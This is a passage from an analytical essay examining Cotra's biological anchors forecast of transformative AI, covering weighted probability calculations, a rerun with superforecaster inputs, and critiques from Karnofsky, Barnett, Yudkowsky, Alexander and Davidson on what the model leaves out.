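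A rough version of the calculation treats each distribution as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the median with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. That width is reasonable for the neural network anchors, though the actual distributions have irregular shapes, and those for the lifetime and evolution anchors are skewed. The calculation keeps the 10% probability that the requirement is larger than all six anchors.

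| Anchor | Weight | Share affordable in 2030 | Share affordable in 2050 | Share affordable in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 55% | 98% | 100% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 20% | 87% | 99% |
| Genome | 10% | 5% | 67% | 97% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 3% | 61% | 95% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 0.1% | 26% | 78% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0% | 5% | 55% |
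| **Weighted total** | 90% | 8% | 52% | 80% |

The lifetime and short-horizon anchors provide nearly seven of the eight percentage points of probability for 2030. The short-horizon anchor alone provides four, even though its median requires about 350 times as much effective compute as a developer would have. The near-term forecast therefore depends heavily on the low end of the short-horizon distribution, which is harder to estimate than the middle.

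The medium-horizon anchor largely determines when the total reaches 50%. The three cheaper anchors have a combined weight of 35%, so they can't reach 50% alone. If they were certain to be affordable and the two most expensive anchors were certain not to be, the total would be exactly 50% when effective compute reached the medium-horizon median. In the 2050 column, the three cheaper anchors contribute 29 points instead of 35, and the two most expensive contribute about four instead of none. These differences nearly cancel out, and the medium-horizon anchor adds 18 points, which brings the total to about 51%.

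If someone leaves the template unchanged, the same method gives about 12% by 2030, 37% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The 2030 figure is higher than Cotra's because the lifetime anchor has too much weight. The later figures are lower than hers, mainly because the calculation includes no algorithmic progress.

### Why the forecast rises quickly and then levels off

With hard limits, effective compute reaches the median requirement of the lifetime anchor in about 2029 and of the short-horizon anchor in 2037. It reaches the genome and medium-horizon medians in about 2044, the long-horizon median in 2063 and the evolution median in 2078.

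*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes Cotra's chart, in which all the anchors except evolution have reached 50% by about 2060. The evolution anchor reaches it in about 2090, 12 years later than it would with hard limits. This suggests that in Cotra's spreadsheet, prices, spending and algorithms change more and more slowly as they approach their limits. This gradual slowing would also explain why her forecast for 2050 is a few percentage points lower than the rough calculation.

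How much a higher requirement delays the forecast depends on how fast effective compute is growing. Under the medium-horizon anchor, with hard limits:

- In the 2030s, prices, spending and algorithms are all improving, and effective compute grows tenfold about every 2.4 years.
- From 2045 to 2078, algorithms have reached their limit and spending grows only with the economy, so a tenfold increase takes about 7.5 years.
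- After 2078, a dollar buys no more compute than before, and a tenfold increase would take 78 years.

A tenfold increase in the compute requirement therefore delays the date by a couple of years if training was going to become affordable in the 2030s, but pushes it far beyond the end of the forecast if training was going to become affordable in 2080. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* attributes the flat end of Cotra's chart to the limits on prices and algorithms.

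### The best-guess forecast

With Cotra's preferred inputs, her spreadsheet gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Hadshar gives 46% for 2050 and the same figures for the other years. The forecast reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, but doesn't reach 90% this century.

The probability rises by about two percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050, and by an average of 0.6 points a year after that. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives roughly 20% by 2036, the year in Open Philanthropy's original question. That is about twice the 10% that the organisation had been using as a minimum.

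The forecast gives a 22% chance that training will still be unaffordable in 2100, after 75 years of progress. The rough calculation gives 20%. Half of that 20% comes from the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Most of the rest comes from the evolution and long-horizon anchors, because their distributions include many requirements that a developer couldn't meet even in 2100.

### The conservative and aggressive versions

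Cotra also estimated that other defensible inputs could move the median to as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

The conservative date is 28 years after her best guess and the aggressive date is only 12 years before it, but the two gaps are closer in size when measured in orders of magnitude of compute. Under the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute grows by a factor of about 460 (2.7 orders of magnitude) between 2040 and 2052, and by a factor of about 3,200 (3.5 orders of magnitude) between 2052 and 2080. The conservative date is so much further away mainly because effective compute grows more slowly after mid-century.

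One known difference in the conservative version is the cost of the largest training run in 2025, which Hadshar gives as $300 million instead of $1 billion. If spending still doubles every two years, it reaches 1% of GDP by about 2046, compared with 2042 in the best-guess version, so the change matters only for the earlier years. In the rough calculation, the probability by 2030 falls from 8% to 6%, while the probability by 2050 doesn't change. Moving the median to 2080 requires much larger changes to other inputs.

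Changing the weights can move the median by about two decades, even if the projections for prices, spending and algorithms stay the same. Cotra's own weights give an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one that requires less compute, is enough. She also considers a chance of one third defensible. If the difference goes to the evolution anchor, the rough calculation reaches 50% in about 2070 instead of 2049.

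### Running the model with tournament forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. Some questions covered compute prices, spending on the largest AI training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's spreadsheet. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three main questions.

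The tournament had no questions about how much compute a transformative model needs, so the rerun keeps Cotra's requirement distribution and weights. It also keeps her limits on prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

| | Cotra in 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
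| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2 or 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for the training requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| **Probability by 2030** | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| **Probability by 2050** | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
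| **Probability by 2100** | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| **Median year** | 2052 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

The last two columns come from the ranges that forecasters gave alongside their best estimates. For the most aggressive version, Hadshar used the group's median answers for the lowest plausible hardware price, the highest plausible spending and the highest plausible efficiency. The most conservative version uses the opposite ends. She treats the two versions as the ends of a 90% confidence interval. If the three inputs vary independently, though, it's much less likely that all three would be extreme in the same direction than that one would be, so the interval is probably too wide.

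The experts' forecasts were around an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but mostly led to similar results. The exception was the experts' most aggressive version, which gave about a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 32% for the superforecasters. Too few AI specialists answered these questions for Hadshar to analyse them separately.

### Which inputs cause the drop

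With the superforecasters' median inputs, a developer in 2050 can buy about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 16,000 times less than with Cotra's. A dollar buys about nine times less compute, but spending differs much more: the largest run in 2050 costs about $275 million in the superforecasters' version and $510 billion in Cotra's.

Each row below starts from Cotra's best guess, with spending doubling every two years, and changes one input to the rough calculation.

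| Change | Probability by 2050 in the rough calculation |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| A dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 | 54% |
| The training requirement halves every 1.6 years | 53% |
| The largest run in 2025 costs $35 million | 48% |
| The price of compute halves every 4.1 years | 41% |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 36% |
| Both changes to spending | 24% |
| All five changes | 18% |

Slower growth in spending is the biggest single cause, as Hadshar also found, and the slower fall in prices comes second.

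Starting spending and its doubling time have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest. If spending doubles every two years, a lower starting point matters little, because even spending that starts at $35 million per run reaches about $200 billion by 2050, not far below the cap. If spending doubles only every 8.4 years, it never gets close to the cap, and the lower starting point reduces affordable compute by a factor of nearly 30 throughout the forecast.

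Faster algorithmic progress makes little difference because the rerun keeps Cotra's limits on how far such progress can reduce compute requirements. With a halving time of 1.6 years, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its limit in about 2041 instead of 2045, so by 2050 its requirement is the same in both versions. This also explains why Hadshar got similar results after lengthening the superforecasters' halving time to allow for slower progress on transformative models than on image classifiers.

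In the most aggressive version, a dollar buys about three times as much compute by 2050 as in Cotra's version, and algorithms improve faster too. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is still only 32%, because developers spend only about $930 million on the largest training run, less than Cotra expected them to spend by 2025.

### How much weight the rerun deserves

Part of the gap exists because Cotra and the superforecasters answered different questions. Cotra asked how much a company would spend if it saw a real chance of training a transformative model. The superforecasters predicted how much someone would actually spend on the largest AI experiment, and many estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. People who doubt that transformative AI is coming would expect spending to grow more slowly.

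The price questions also differed. The tournament question was about the retail price of a widely used processor. Cotra's figures include improvements specific to machine learning, such as less precise arithmetic, and her revised 2022 estimate also includes the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks those discounts explain most of the gap between the superforecasters' starting price and the revised estimate. She attributes the long-run disagreement about prices mainly to the chance of new technologies such as optical computing.

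The superforecasters' spending predictions soon proved too low. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023, developers had spent more on a single training run than the median forecast for 2024. Poleg's chart puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which the superforecasters' median inputs don't reach until around 2050. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was much closer than the superforecasters' $35 million.

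The 20% figure is a poor estimate of when training will become affordable, because the largest cause of the drop is the input that has performed worst. It is more useful as a test of how much the model depends on continued growth in spending. Moderate corrections to Cotra's inputs don't cause a similar drop. One example assumes that a dollar buys 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 and the largest run costs $650 million. If prices halve every 2.6 years, spending doubles every three years, and requirements halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years depending on the anchor, the spreadsheet gives about 53% by 2050. Cheaper compute and faster algorithmic progress more than make up for the lower spending.

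The rerun also doesn't represent what the superforecasters believed about transformative AI. With their median inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The survey's definition of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, which is less growth than Cotra's definition requires. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model's other assumptions, especially its distribution for the training requirement.

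That distribution also determines how much the spending and price forecasts matter. If the compute requirement equals the anchor's median, replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' moves the date when training becomes affordable from about 2029 to 2034 under the lifetime anchor, and from about 2044 to 2081 under the medium-horizon anchor.

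## What the structure of the calculation leaves out

The forecast could be wrong even if every input to the spreadsheet were right, because the calculation only estimates when somebody could pay for one training run of the required size. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had spent most of her effort on the high-level structure and hadn't pinned down many of the inputs. She also acknowledged several simplifications in the structure.

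### Affordable is not the same as built

Karnofsky points out in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that besides paying for computation, a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps most importantly, set up training so that the model gets a huge number of tries at the task. That last step may be prohibitively difficult for work such as scientific research. The spreadsheet has no input for any of these requirements, so it can give a date that is too early.

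The calculation also leaves out how long the training run takes. Filan raised this with Cotra, using the example of a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a computer that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would take about 300 years. Renting 300 such computers for one year would cost about the same, so developers could avoid most of the delay if the work can be done in parallel. Cotra replied that it often can. With 100 million data points, for example, developers often do best by processing 100,000 at a time, which leaves only 1,000 steps to run one after another.

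Long horizons make this harder, because each step lasts at least as long as a data point. If a run still needed only 1,000 steps, a horizon of 8.8 subjective hours would take about a year at human speed. A horizon of one subjective year would take 1,000 years, so the model would have to run 1,000 times faster than a person to finish within a year. Cotra was unsure whether this would work for the evolution anchor or the longest horizons. She left the delay out partly because it mainly affects late dates and she cared more about early ones.

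The forecast could also be too late, because a group of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone could train a single transformative one. Karnofsky expects something like this, with narrow systems first proving useful at a limited set of tasks, which would bring in money, attention and usage data. Developers would then build broader systems, until some combination of them automated enough of science and technology to be transformative.

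On Cotra's reasoning, the model's probabilities for transformative AI are probably too high for the early years and too low for the late ones. A shortage of data or training environments matters most early on, when developers have had little time to fix it. Other routes to transformative AI become more likely the longer researchers have to find them. She thought these considerations added less uncertainty than the model already contained, but she still made her own distribution somewhat wider than the spreadsheet's.

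The calculation also depends on the claim that some amount of computation in the biological range would have been enough to produce transformative AI with 2020 methods and a few years of design work. Cotra said that anyone who gives this claim only a 10% chance will put the probability of transformative AI this century at about 10% at most. The spreadsheet allows for breakthroughs only by slowly reducing the probability that all six anchors are too low. When she kept that probability at 10% throughout, the 2100 forecast fell from nearly 80% to about 70%. Removing steady algorithmic progress lowered the 2100 forecast more, to 60%, and the 2036 forecast from about 20% to 12%. She argued that breakthroughs might bring transformative AI sooner but weren't necessary for it.

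### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the model and still finds it useful. He contrasts it with a climate model, which estimates each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combines them into a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to be significant, so Karnofsky uses it to judge which probabilities someone could reasonably defend, not to identify the most likely year.

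| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The model projects that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most topics he would call that a 60% to 65% probability, but he goes lower here because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. He finds the scenarios for transformative AI by 2036 plausible but thinks each one needs several uncertain things to go right.

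Reading the model this way makes missing factors matter less, but the bounds still depend on the model's inputs. Barnett notes that under Cotra's own conservative assumptions, by 2100 developers don't get very close to affording as much computation as evolution used. Someone who expects slow hardware progress therefore has less reason to accept Karnofsky's bounds for 2060 and 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method more fundamentally. According to Scott Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and also expected a paradigm shift that nobody could represent as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that most of his criticism seems to target assumptions that Cotra explicitly doesn't make, about how developers will build transformative AI and how her compute estimates relate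 to an overall forecast. This is a good defence of Karnofsky's use of the model, but a weaker defence of quoting the median year as a prediction.

Alexander agrees with Cotra that progress would be smooth and measurable. As of 2026, he saw no change large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover something better first. Alexander thinks this was a good reason to expect earlier dates, even though existing methods improved faster than Cotra forecast.

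### Progress that doesn't respond to AI

The spreadsheet projects spending, compute prices and algorithmic efficiency separately, and each depends only on the year. An AI system that earned its developer $100 billion would therefore not change the projected budget for the next one, and neither would an expensive failure.

Cotra told Filan that she would improve the spending projection by modelling companies' incentives in more detail. She would ask how much of the profit a company could keep, how much it could borrow, how much revenue AI was already returning to investors, and how uncertain they would still be about the result.

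She also tested the effect of higher spending. Starting at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability that training would be affordable within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half years raised the probability that it would be affordable by 2036 from 20% to 25%. A strong response from investors would therefore change the forecast, especially for the early dates, but the cap on spending limits its effect later.

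Karnofsky describes a wider feedback loop. Profitable AI products attract investment, which speeds up improvements in algorithms and hardware, which make more products profitable. He thinks the model somewhat understates the case for transformative AI by 2036 because it leaves this loop out. If investors lost interest, the same loop could slow progress, so omitting it could also make the forecast too early.

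AI can also speed up the research itself. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model adds this effect. It keeps Cotra's training requirement but allows systems trained with less computation to do some of the work of a fully capable system. As developers train larger models with better algorithms, AI takes over more tasks in the economy and in research on hardware and software. That work makes effective compute grow faster, so developers reach the full requirement sooner.

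A simplified example with invented speed-ups shows how this shortens the wait. Suppose developers need a million times more effective compute, which grows tenfold every 2.4 years. Without feedback, they get there in about 14 years. Now suppose AI has no effect on progress over the first two orders of magnitude, makes it 25% faster over the next two, and doubles its speed over the last two. The wait falls to

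$$4.8 + \frac{4.8}{1.25} + \frac{4.8}{2} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

Most of the saving comes near the end, when AI systems can do the largest share of the work.

Adding feedback to Cotra's spreadsheet would also mean raising its limits on algorithmic progress. Otherwise, faster research would only bring those limits forward.

According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, based on data from 2020 to 2025, and got 2030. In this comparison, correcting the inputs moved the date by 13 years, slightly more than the 10 years from adding feedback.

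In 2026, Alexander thought that AI's contribution to its own improvement had "barely begun to have effects". If he was right, the missing feedback can't explain why AI had already progressed faster than Cotra expected, though it could still make her later dates too late. He offered this as a general judgement, without a measurement. The share of code or experiments that AI systems produce wouldn't measure the effect either, because research speeds up only as much as the remaining bottlenecks allow. If AI did half of the work instantly and the same researchers did the rest, they would finish at most twice as fast. To measure the feedback that Davidson models, someone would have to estimate how much more slowly hardware and algorithms would improve without AI's help.

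### Horizons that stay the same length

Cotra concedes that a better model would let horizons shorten over time, but her six anchors keep the same horizon ranges and relative weights from 2025 to 2100.

One way horizons could shorten is for a model trained on short problems to learn a method that also works on long ones. For instance, a large enough model that practises arithmetic on numbers of increasing length might learn the general rules and then handle much longer numbers than it had seen. Cotra thinks some important skills could transfer in this way, since people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away even though evolution selected them over single generations.

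Developers might also avoid running the model for the whole length of a task. If the model makes a decision in an hour and the consequences take a year to appear, they need to simulate the year but can stop running the model after the first hour. Cotra expects the simulation to take much less computation than the model, so this could greatly reduce the computation needed for each data point.

Training could also need less human feedback if judging behaviour is easier than producing it. People could rate a small number of examples, and developers could use those ratings to train a small model that predicts human approval. The small model could then repeatedly give feedback to a much larger one.

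These improvements can only enter the spreadsheet as algorithmic progress, and its limits on that progress leave little room for them. Moving from the median long horizon to the median medium horizon reduces the training requirement by a factor of about 1,000. The long-horizon anchor limits total improvement to a factor of 10,000, which leaves only a factor of ten for better architectures, better use of data and everything else. Moving from the medium range to the short range would use up all the improvement the medium-horizon anchor allows.

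Changing the weights over time would be a more direct solution. If all 15 percentage points of the long-horizon anchor's weight had moved to the medium-horizon anchor by 2050, and 15 of the medium-horizon anchor's points had moved to the short-horizon one, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 would rise from 52% to 61% in the rough calculation with bell curves. The size of this shift in weights is invented, but its direction follows from Cotra's own expectation.

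She told Filan that she kept the weights fixed because changing them would have meant inventing a smooth path for each probability, which seemed complicated, and because she didn't think such changes were important. Her example, from their discussion of breakthroughs, was a lifetime anchor whose chance of working rises from 5% in 2020 to 50% by 2080. Her defence is reasonable for breakthroughs, which she considered unnecessary, but weaker for shorter horizons, because in Part 3 she describes how developers might achieve them and expects progress within a decade or two.

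### One run and no running costs

The biological anchors model assumes that all the affordable computation goes into training one system, which has to be transformative by itself. Cotra acknowledges in Part 3 that people might make up for a system's weaknesses and still get enough value from it for it to count as transformative. If they can, or if several specialised systems could do the same work at lower cost, the forecast date is too late.

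The budget leaves out the computation spent on running the trained model. F, the computation per subjective second, affects the result only through the cost of training. But running costs could matter, because Cotra's virtual worker is supposed to be about as cheap as a person.

Her inputs imply that they usually wouldn't. At her central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, an hour of work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At her projected prices, that hour would cost $90 in 2025, about $22 in 2030, $1.40 in 2040 and 9 cents in 2050. A model with an F of 10¹⁹ would cost 1,000 times as much to run, but in the neural network cases it would also need about 250,000 times as much computation to train. Even under the short-horizon anchor, developers couldn't afford to train it until the mid-2060s, when an hour of its work would cost about a dollar.

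Systems that reason at length before answering weaken this argument. Developers made them a major part of AI progress from 2024 onwards. Such a system may generate thousands of words of reasoning for a single answer, and letting it reason for longer can improve the answer without more training. A developer can therefore replace some training computation with computation during use.

Cotra's spreadsheet can represent the benefit of longer reasoning as a lower training requirement. For example, if longer reasoning improved a system as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, training at the medium-horizon median would become affordable in about 2041 instead of 2044.

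The spreadsheet wouldn't include the cost of that reasoning. If the system needed 100 times as much computation as Cotra assumes to do an hour of human work, that hour would cost about $2,200 in 2030, $140 in 2040 and $9 in 2050. At the 2030 and 2040 prices, the system could be affordable to train but too expensive to use for most jobs. Reasoning at length therefore makes the training forecast earlier, but it also makes affordable training a less reliable sign that a system is ready for widespread use.

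Long reasoning can also increase the compute needed for training. When developers reward a system only for its final answer, everything it writes beforehand is part of the same data point. At the human reading speed that Cotra uses to define a subjective second, 10,000 words of reasoning last about 50 subjective minutes. This is within her medium-horizon range, even if a person could answer the question in a few minutes. How much this raises the average horizon depends on the share of training that uses such long reasoning.

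Cotra anticipated part of this development when she suggested chaining short reasoning steps to make difficult decisions, an idea similar to Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. In her version, the extra reasoning mainly helps to train a better model. Reasoning systems also use computing power for it each time they answer a question.

Alexander identifies the arrival of these systems as one of only two sharp changes in AI's measured progress. The other came around 2010, when the size of training runs began to grow faster, and Cotra's projections already included it. He doubts that the later change explains much of her error, because it affected something she wasn't measuring and was probably too small to matter in a calculation spanning so many orders of magnitude. That is plausible for the median, but a tenfold reduction in the training requirement matters more for the near-term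 forecast, since a developer's budget in 2030 falls well short of most of the anchors' medians.

### Single values for uncertain projections

Barnett mainly objects that Cotra uses single values for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. He argues that including her uncertainty about them would make the forecast much wider. Before 2020, he thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report didn't narrow that range much for him.

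He complained that some readers treated the distribution around 2052 as if it represented all the uncertainty about the date, but he wasn't accusing Cotra of hiding the rest.

A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that greater uncertainty makes very late dates more likely, but should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

The rough calculation suggests that both effects are smaller than they sound. Each anchor's distribution already has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If effective compute had an independent uncertainty of two orders of magnitude, the combined standard deviation would be

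$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$$

orders of magnitude. The probability by 2030 would rise from 8% to 10%, while the probability by 2050 would fall from 52% to 51% and the one by 2100 from 80% to 78%. These changes are small because the training requirement was already so uncertain. An error that moves all the projections in the same direction does much more damage, as the superforecasters' inputs showed.

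Alexander quotes a similar criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for these inputs. Alexander suggests that using distributions might have led to a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more weight to very early dates. Cotra had tested different inputs informally, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median at the time Alexander was writing. In the rough calculation, adding symmetrical uncertainty raises the 2030 figure by only two percentage points, which supports the case for a sensitivity analysis more than the case for wider distributions.
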